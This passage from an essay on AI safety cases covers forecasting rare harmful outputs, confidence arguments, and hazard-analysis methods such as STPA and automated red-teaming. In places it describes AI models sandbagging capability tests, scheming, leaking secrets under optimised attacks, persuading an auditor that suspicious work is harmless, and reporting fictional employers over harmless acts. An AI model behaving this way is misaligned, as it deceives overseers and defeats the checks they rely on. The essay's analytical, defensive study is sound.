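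Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent deployment. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed from a single run of the model.

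The straight-line forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

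Two more experiments were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In the other, they generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, though a model's quiz answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

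They also forecast the chance that at least one query gets the harmful answer when users ask each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to get that answer, because many small probabilities add up.

In all of these experiments, the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test, and both drew their queries from the same source. Going from 1,000 test queries to the running example's billion conversations a year would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to still work, since the line has to extend only a little further on logarithmic axes. But the extension looks short only because the axes are logarithmic, and the tail can still bend away from the line between a thousand and a billion queries.

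### Where the forecasts fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

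They trace the error to three sources. When the line is fitted to only the ten highest test scores, chance variation in those scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query that is missing from the test set makes it too low. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one 94% of the time. A test set of 1,000 would usually include some of these attacks, but it could still miss a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100,000.

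A developer can't correct for this by always adding a margin in one direction. Schwarzer and Niekum found that, on a score very similar to the offensive-word one, the average forecast for one model was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The average forecast was also too high on several other scores, perhaps because a straight line doesn't account for the ceiling on those scores.

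One proposal is to train the model until its worst scores fall near the line used for the forecast, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, training still improved the forecast, but the worst prompt's chance of extracting the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

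### Making the failure common

Another way to estimate a tiny probability is to make the failure happen often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain trigger word, and half of those prompts make a model fail, so that the true failure rate is 1 in 2 million. A tester who samples prompts at random will probably never see the word. If she puts it in half of her 1,000 prompts, she will see about 250 failures. She has made the word 500,000 times too common, so she divides by 500,000:

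250/1,000 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 2 million.

Finding an input that triggers the failure is the hard part. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling, which looks for such inputs, with a method that doesn't need them. Using three small language models and eight sources of random text, they estimated how often a model would give a particular token (a word or part of a word) the highest probability of coming next. The chosen tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton established these with over 4 billion runs per case, but allowed each method only 65,536.

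Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. One version adjusted each position in the text separately, and the other explored combinations by making one change at a time. Their alternative method extrapolated from activations, the numbers inside a model from which it computes its output. They split the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs give over 4 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

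Both versions of importance sampling beat the method that recombined activations, which beat a simple bell-curve extrapolation. The extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Of the two importance sampling versions, the one that adjusted each position separately did better on the smaller models, and the one that explored combinations did better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in activations because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such inputs, but anyone can estimate the probability of a given output by treating the outputs as random. A search would have a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only on a signal its testers couldn't guess. The experiments don't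 show whether activations would reveal that misbehaviour, because they covered only single tokens produced in response to mostly meaningless text.

Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a real tester would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a scoring rule that can handle zeros and a new estimator based on splitting. Splitting breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, just as a chance of 1 in a billion is nine successive chances of 1 in 10. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat the older activation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older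 method could win because it tends to overestimate. That tendency might make it reasonable to prefer the older method in a safety case.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to whole answers. The method alters a model's activations to make it less safe, samples from the altered version and corrects for the change. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. The paper also shows that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

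Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

The method requires access to a model's internals. But in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting with only prompts and responses. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their prompts come from a random generator built on a second language model, and changing that second model changes the probabilities. They say their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

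### Failures without a score

All of these methods extrapolate the tail of a quantity that somebody chose to measure. They forecast roughly how often a behaviour will occur, assuming that queries keep coming from the same source and the tail keeps its shape. In the running example, such a forecast could improve the estimate for a listed pathway, such as help with biological weapons, but not for unlisted ones.

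A score can also miss part of the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum scored only the first token of each reply. When they sampled longer replies from one untrained model, it leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies. In 170 of those, the leak came only after the first token.

A developer also cannot confirm that the tail keeps its shape by checking that test queries resemble deployment queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in the far tail. Their construction adds a dangerous kind of query that makes up 2 in every N queries, where N is the total number in the deployment. A deployment of a billion queries would include at least one of this kind 86% of the time, but a test of a million would include none 99.8% of the time.

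Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their simulated deployments. A million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but warn that even this would not be enough if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations don't bring out well enough.

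### Dragon kings

Sometimes the largest events have a different cause from the rest. Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich named such events dragon kings and collected examples from six systems in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). "King" refers to countries where wealth follows a Pareto distribution except for the royal family, who are far richer than the distribution predicts. "Dragon" suggests a different kind of animal.

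*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a computer model in which the frequency of small events can be a poor guide to that of the largest. Blocks joined by springs are dragged over a rough surface and slip in groups of many sizes, with slips becoming rarer with size in a regular pattern. If the springs are stiff enough, the blocks synchronise, and the whole system slips far more often than that pattern would suggest. Copies of one AI model, which share its flaws, might behave similarly if they began to act on each other's output. Statistics on their separate, minor errors would then be a poor guide to how often they would fail together.

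Sornette regards dragon kings as a hopeful idea because extreme events with a separate mechanism might give warning signs. He and Ouillon cite the fall in oil prices that began in July 2008, which Sornette and others had predicted in June. If extreme events are only ordinary ones that kept growing, nobody can tell in advance which will become disasters. Sornette and Ouillon associate this view with Taleb's black swans and think it encourages irresponsibility.

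Critics doubt that anyone can reliably identify dragon kings. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, ask how one can know that an extreme observation is more than the normal variation in a random sample. This is especially hard to know when the tail is heavy. With the tail index of 0.55 for nuclear losses, the largest of n losses has about a one in four chance of being over ten times the level that one loss in n should exceed, so an event that far off the curve needs no special explanation. The fitted curve may also be wrong, in which case the supposed dragon king shows only that the fit is bad.

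Sornette accepts that there is no single method for diagnosing dragon kings, and he and Ouillon call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. The evidence is better where researchers can observe the mechanism behind an event as well as its size. One study that Sornette and Ouillon review covers 418,438 physics papers. Those with more than about 1,500 citations lay above the curve and had also gained citations differently, with steadier and more self-sustaining growth.

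A more basic weakness of the statistical tests, for a safety case, is that they can detect a dragon king only after one has appeared in the data. A developer whose model has never caused a catastrophe has no outlier to test. The developer could still look for conditions that might produce one, such as many copies of a model depending on each other, but someone would first have to think of the mechanism.

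## Confidence and doubt inside a safety case

When someone thinks of a mechanism that could defeat the developer's argument, the safety case should record it next to the claim it threatens. Safety engineers call such an entry a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference. The word comes from philosophy, where John Pollock and others used it for information that undoes an otherwise reasonable conclusion.

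Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, because the model scored badly on a written test about laboratory problems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types of defeater, and this claim could face all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, outside testers may have got the model to guide a novice through a difficult step.
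- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The model may have recognised the test and answered badly on purpose.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim. The low score may be genuine, but a novice in a real laboratory could send the model photographs and ask what went wrong.

An unlisted pathway is usually an undercutting defeater, because it can make the total wrong even if every listed figure is right.

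### Removing doubts one at a time

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in *Eliminative Induction* that engineers have no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case deserves. They propose basing that confidence on eliminative induction, which supports a conclusion by ruling out the reasons it might be false. A long record without failures instead supports a conclusion by accumulating successes. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats confidence as the "absence of doubt" and says it grows as the safety case's author removes doubts.

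In an eliminative argument about the biological claim, the developer might start by listing the reasons the claim could be false, one of which is that the model deliberately held back during the test. To check this, the developer trains the model to do its best on such questions and finds that the score barely changes. That removes much of the doubt but raises a smaller one, since a scheming model might resist the training too. The developer then looks for evidence about that, and continues until the remaining doubts are small enough to report and accept.

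The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies eliminative argumentation even to mathematical proofs inside safety cases, raising doubts about claims, evidence and inferences. A valid proof can still describe a simplified system that differs from the real one.

The method's weak point is that the list of doubts may be incomplete. A team that has raised five doubts and removed four may feel that it is nearly finished, while a team that missed the fifth doubt and removed the other four would appear to have finished, although it knows less.

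It is also unclear whether removing a doubt merely restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it or increases that confidence, and Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The answer probably depends on whether the reader had already lowered her confidence to allow for problems she couldn't name. If she had, she can now be slightly more confident than before the doubt was raised. If she had never thought of the problem, she only returns to her earlier confidence. But if an outsider had to point the problem out, the reader might also conclude that the developer has missed others.

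### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is the most developed method for handling doubt in a safety case. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning confidence that further information would not overturn (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). The safety case's author builds a case for the top claim, then a case against it, and finally assesses the remaining doubts.

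Barrett and colleagues tried the method on Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template. They expanded the branch about attacks unlike any seen before, where the template relies on a plan to notice and respond to new attacks. Their expanded version, invented for illustration, includes the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the team revises the safety case within five, and the developer shuts the model down within one more day.

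Three steps that take one, five and one units of time take seven in total only if no time passes between them. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to write that assumption down as a side-claim. The conclusion then follows by logic alone, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the stated claims. This makes hidden assumptions easier to find.

The lowest claims rest on evidence, and the author has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. A high probability after seeing the evidence does not show this, because the author may have been nearly certain beforehand. If C is the claim and E the evidence, one measure of what the evidence added, named after Keynes, is

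log [P(C|E) / P(C)].

If the author's confidence rose from 94% to 95%, the ratio is about 1.01 and its logarithm is close to zero, so the evidence added almost no support.

A second piece of evidence adds most when it differs from the first. Suppose a developer is 80% confident after one test that its model is safe, and a safe model would pass a second test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model that passed the first test would pass the second only 30% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 93%. If the tests are so alike that the dangerous model would pass the second 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence only to 81%.

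In the negative case, reviewers look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues include two against the seven-day claim: cyberattacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the model online might ignore the shutdown protocol. The team has to investigate each defeater and either record why it is wrong or, if it is right, change the system or the argument. Until then, the claim and every claim above it, up to the top claim, count as unsupported, even if the developer has listed the doubt in an appendix.

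Some doubts will remain. Assurance 2.0 allows these residual doubts only if they are minor and somebody explicitly assesses and accepts the risk they pose. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method does not explain how to make that assessment.

### Doubts that nobody has raised

The demanding part of Assurance 2.0 is its standard of indefeasibility. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes it from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Knowing that a system is safe would require omniscience, so people can at best have a well-justified belief that it is. That belief counts as justified only if they have dealt with doubts and objections so thoroughly that no new information would change their judgement.

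For hazards that nobody has conceived of, it matters a lot how one reads that last condition. Read literally, it requires that no information exists that would change the developer's mind. A developer can't check this, because it would have to know about information it doesn't have. Proponents also offer a more realistic version, which requires only that the developer cannot imagine any such information. A developer can meet that standard through lack of imagination. In 1930, a careful safety case for the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer might have met it.

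The standard is still useful for known doubts because it prevents a team from ignoring them. But when a case has no open defeaters, a reader can't use the standard to determine whether the system is safe or the search for defeaters was incomplete.

Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem in the branch on new cyberattacks. Monitoring might miss an unfamiliar attack, and Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment of that residual doubt. But nobody can estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack they can't describe, so the method leads back to the question that monitoring was supposed to settle.

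One option they suggest exploring is to argue that the system is resilient, which does not require naming the hazard. For example, a robot arm too weak to injure anyone is safe against every kind of bad code that could make it hit someone, including kinds nobody has thought of. This protects only against that route to harm, though, and the same arm might still knock over a flask of acid.

### Putting a number on confidence

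Confidence in a claim about risk is different from the level of risk claimed. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. The prediction is sunshine, and the 95% success rate measures how far to trust it. A developer can make a weaker claim about risk and support it with more confidence.

To calculate a figure for the seven-day claim, they gave each part of the argument an invented probability.

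| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability that its side-claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a new attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| The team revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |

The side-claim that no time passes between the steps has a probability of 80%, which brings the number of probabilities to seven. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine them. The product method multiplies them as if they were independent, which gives 17%. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts (40%, 20%, 10% and so on) and subtracts the total from 100% to get a lower limit on confidence. Here the doubts total 150%, so the lower limit is zero.

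Working backwards, Barrett and colleagues then found that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, whichever method one uses. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in predictions about how managers will behave in an emergency. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 equally doubtful parts would need 99.95% for each. Even 95% confidence in the whole case may be too low, because a 5% chance that the argument is flawed can add far more risk than the listed pathways do.

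The calculation also tends to penalise thoroughness, because adding a claim to the argument can only lower the result. In the example, overlooking the possibility that time might pass between the steps would have raised the product from 17% to 22%. A hazard missing from the case does not lower the result. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adjusting the numbers by hand to give credit for thoroughness, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases hard to compare.

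Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the individual probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities came closer to how often things happened. The panel then judged eight defeaters in the cyberattack template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and so defeat the training meant to reveal their abilities.

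Repeated runs of the model gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human panels. But runs of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right. Good calibration is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall rate, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

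In 2017, Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, reviewed earlier proposals for quantifying confidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, the two found that proponents usually illustrated their techniques with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases, and that the techniques could give implausible results. A formula that averaged confidence over 100 hazards, for example, would give 99% if the developer had dealt perfectly with 99 of them and ignored the last. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. In another study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 interviewees had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

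In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) responded with a method that uses Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest possible probability of a combination when nobody knows how its parts depend on each other. For the seven figures above, the bounds would be 0% and 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby show that the method avoids the implausible results in Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, though they still treat logic and the search for defeaters as the main tests of a case. This does not meet the demand for validation, which would require comparing confidence figures with how real safety cases turned out.

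The numbers are more useful for comparisons. In the example, refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise the product from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about managers would raise it only to 20%. A team short of time could reasonably start with detection, even if it didn't trust any of the three percentages.

### A trial with a 1-in-10,000 target

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a fuller example. A team of four spent 12 weeks on a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

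The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. This happens to be the figure in the running example, but the harms are much smaller: a single death or a loss above $10 million would count. The team divided the allowance as follows:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm that people cause on purpose
- 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes
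- 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own

These add up to exactly 1 in 10,000. However, the trial covered only scheming and left the other two to separate safety cases, so three quarters of the allowance depended on arguments outside the project.

The team's table of defeaters has 18 entries, each with a status and a severity. One is that the agent may act faster than people can respond. Another is that the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 has "no derivation" and that nobody had assessed the confidence it deserved. A third is an open entry about the safety case's own incompleteness, which safety cases rarely include. It challenges the side-claim that the team had identified all residual risks, because working with the agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. The team rated its severity high and noted that more evidence or better arguments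 could not resolve it.

The table lists the missing derivation as only moderate, which seems too lenient. The smaller allowances all come from dividing the figure that lacks a derivation, so they are no better founded than it is.

Barrett and colleagues also wanted to know whether the person who approves a system understands the case for it. They ask the decision-maker to keep a "residual-incomprehension register", a list of things she does not fully understand. For each, she records how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she must resolve the gap, explain why she can rely on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. These are some of the entries for RobotCorp, with team members playing the decision-maker.

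| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 | Its role only | No | Record the gap and take no action |
| A coding agent's possible failures, which nobody can list in full | Partial | Yes | Rely on limits to the harm that hold for any failure |
| How well the oversight controls perform | Its role only | Yes | Resolve, rely on others or don't decide |
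| How the 1-in-10,000 target was derived | None | Yes | Resolve, rely on others or don't decide |

The last entry is more serious than the table of defeaters suggests. The figure has no derivation, so the decision-maker can't rely on someone else who understands how it was derived. She has to get a derivation or refuse to base her decision on the figure.

The register can also include unease that a reviewer can't yet put into an argument. One participant looked at the five oversight controls, each of which closed a different gap, and wrote, "The total completeness here makes me wary in and of itself". Barrett and colleagues treat such unease as a reason to look for suppressed facts or unexamined assumptions. If investigation doesn't resolve it, it becomes a defeater.

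The team started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed for harmful scheming. That argument relied on Google's internal oversight, which customers who buy the model don't get. The exercise led the team to add physical limits on the robots and stricter checks on code. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls.

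This is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. RobotCorp is fictional, most of the evidence for the new controls did not yet exist, and the case was too immature for any confidence figures. The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them. Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, and no second team used another method for comparison.

### The case against safety cases

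Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues repeat an example from her paper, in which an outside review found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. A person involved said the reviewers found this partly because they had no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

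The best-known evidence for her view is Haddon-Cave's official review of the Nimrod crash (2009). It found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The case left the fatal fire risk unresolved, although the hazard was foreseeable. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recommend safety cases but cite the review as a warning about organisations that adopt the documents without the attitude behind them.

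Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved fire risk would have left the Nimrod's top claim unsupported. But the Ministry of Defence could have ignored that rule too, or called the risk minor, so a strict method helps only if somebody is willing to stop the project.

Barrett and colleagues respond to the concern about bias by proposing an adversarial process. The developer argues for safety as strongly as it can, and challengers inside and outside the company try to defeat the argument, as opposing lawyers do in court. Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. This is plausible for doubts that one side has a motive to hide. The process works less well for hazards that neither side has thought of, because neither will raise them. Opponents with the same training and the same list of known dangers may debate every item without asking what the list omits.

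### Criticism of AI safety cases

Criticism of AI safety cases also comes from people who defend the method in other industries. Feakins and colleagues use aviation to explain why justifying a finished model is not enough. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but their main reason for confidence is a long series of design decisions that made harm less likely. Without a comparable history, an AI safety case risks becoming what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

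This criticism bears on unmodelled risks because decisions made during development, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, can reduce harms that no later test looks for. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a better argument, with controls at each stage from development to use. Its top goal is that the system has no catastrophic impact, yet it covers only two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that pretends to share its developers' aims) and help with weapons of mass destruction. The example is an illustration, not a full case, but it shows that following a system through its whole life does not by itself make the list of hazards complete.

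Feakins and colleagues also reply to critics who would drop safety cases for AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer writing a safety case needs only one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of British military practice, in which assessment continues until a system leaves service, though they suspect that the AI literature may have encouraged the mistake.

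These replies describe good practice well, but they defend the method less well because they attribute each failure to people who did not apply it properly. Defenders say much the same about Nimrod. If every bad safety case counts as misuse, no accident can count against safety cases, and it remains unclear how often organisations manage to use them well.

As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. This resembles Leveson's advice to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether the two kinds of case would work well together. A risk case would at least give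 someone the job of looking for what the developer left out.

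## Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Someone searching for unlisted hazards needs a procedure, because a person who just tries to imagine more dangers tends to come up with variations on familiar ones. Safety engineers have several procedures, but AI developers have been slow to adopt them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

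The procedures are easiest to compare on one invented example. A company uses a coding agent, an AI model that carries out programming tasks by itself. The agent reads the company's code, writes a change, tests it and sends it to a human reviewer, while a second model monitors its work. Once the reviewer approves a change, the company releases it to customers. The company has listed two hazards: the agent might write faulty code, and an outsider might trick it into leaking secrets.

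### HAZOP

Engineers in the process industries developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1970s. A team divides a process into steps and lists the properties of each step, such as its content, amount and timing. It then combines each property with a set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "other than". Each combination suggests a way the step could depart from its design. For each departure that makes sense, the team works out possible causes and consequences and checks which safeguards exist.

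Here are some results for the step in which the agent sends a change to the reviewer.

| Guide word | Departure from the design | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | A change goes out without review | Customers receive a fault that a person would have caught |
| More | The agent sends 300 changes in a day | The reviewer stops reading carefully |
| Part of | The reviewer sees the new code but not the new settings | She approves something she has not understood |
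| As well as | The agent also alters something nobody asked about | An unrelated product breaks |
| Late | The review takes place after release | The company can only repair the damage |

Neither hazard on the company's list covers an overworked reviewer. The team finds this hazard because the guide words require it to examine a step nobody had worried about.

A HAZOP still depends on the people doing it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations can become very large. Ten steps with four properties each and seven guide words give 280 departures and 39,060 pairs of them. A team can get through the 280 but will have to skip nearly all the pairs, so it may miss accidents that happen only when two things go wrong.

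According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), another limitation of HAZOP is its assumption that problems arise only when something departs from the intended design. Suppose the agent works exactly as intended for two years, and by then no engineer at the company understands the code well enough to fix it in an emergency. No guide word leads to that hazard, because nothing departed from the intended design.

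### STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers harm from parts that work as designed. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, set it out with John Thomas in a 2018 handbook. The analysts treat safety as a matter of control and look for instructions that would be dangerous in some situation. For the coding agent, they would proceed in four stages:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent, such as the theft of the company's code, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the agent sending data outside the company.
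2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows the instructions that each person, team or program gives, and the feedback that comes back.
3. For every instruction, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or too short a time.
4. For each unsafe instruction, they work out how it could come about, including through a false belief about the state of the system.

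Mylius applied STPA to a similar system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and can edit code and browse the web. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for such an agent. Mylius's diagram includes 14 entities, including developers, monitoring models, a human auditor and the file store. He followed up one hazard from a list of 18, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders.

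The diagram includes an order to shut the agent down. The responsible team might never give it, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent offline for too long. In Mylius's analysis, the order might come late because managers want urgent research finished first, security staff lack the authority to overrule them, or the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring is enough. In another scenario, a bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody notices because no check confirms that the reset worked. In a third, nothing is broken and messages reach the auditor as the designers intended, but the agent persuades the auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.

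Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. His exercise is modest evidence for this, because the published sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and nobody analysed the same system by another method for comparison. Barrett and colleagues also identified the concern that managers might delay a shutdown, by looking for defeaters. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is more persuasive because the incidents were real, although an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

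The third stage is thorough only for what the diagram includes. If a contractor can restart the agent but is missing from the diagram, the analysts will not consider her instructions. The first stage has the same weakness, because Mylius took his hazards from earlier threat modelling, and STPA will not show how to prevent a loss that nobody has listed.

### Reverse stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, a bank's managers pick a bad event, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculate the losses. If the bank survives on paper, they learn only that this event would not ruin it. In a reverse stress test, they assume the bank has failed and look for events that could have caused it. British regulators began to require reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

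The company with the coding agent could do the same:

1. Define ruin. Every customer's system stops working on the same day, and the company cannot restore them.
2. Work out what must have been true just before. A faulty change reached all customers at once, and the tool for restoring the old version failed as well.
3. Repeat the question for each condition. The company releases changes to everyone at the same time, and the agent maintains the restoring tool too.
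4. Stop at conditions that someone can check today, such as whether the agent has access to both programs.

One flawed agent could damage both the product and the means of repairing it, which makes this a common-cause failure. A team that examined one step at a time might have missed this, because each edit looks harmless by itself.

Working backwards helps because there are far fewer kinds of ruin than routes to it, and people can often say what would destroy them without knowing how it might happen. But the chain stops too early if they fail to think of a cause. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related technique, fishbone analysis, in which analysts draw the possible causes of an event as the bones of a fish. Earlier researchers recommended it for frontier AI because it suits very uncertain situations, but warned that it works badly for competition between developers. In a race, each company's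 haste is both a cause and an effect of the others' haste, which is hard to draw as separate bones.

### Red-teaming and automated audits

HAZOP, STPA and reverse stress tests are done on paper. In red-teaming, people or AI models try to make a system misbehave, which can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Anthropic automated part of this work in October 2025 with a tool called Petri. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model makes up the setting, simulates the users and tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. A third model scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour such as deception, and people read the worst transcripts.

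In a pilot with 14 models and 111 situations, some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for. Anthropic already knew from an earlier model that this could happen. But models sometimes did it even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, a behaviour that few people would have listed in a hazard workshop.

Someone still has to choose the situations, and Anthropic acknowledges that 111 were too few to explore many unusual behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Even a large set of tests can lack variety. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared its catalogue of real incidents with a set of 1,054 tests in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The tests covered three of the twelve kinds of deployment in the catalogue.

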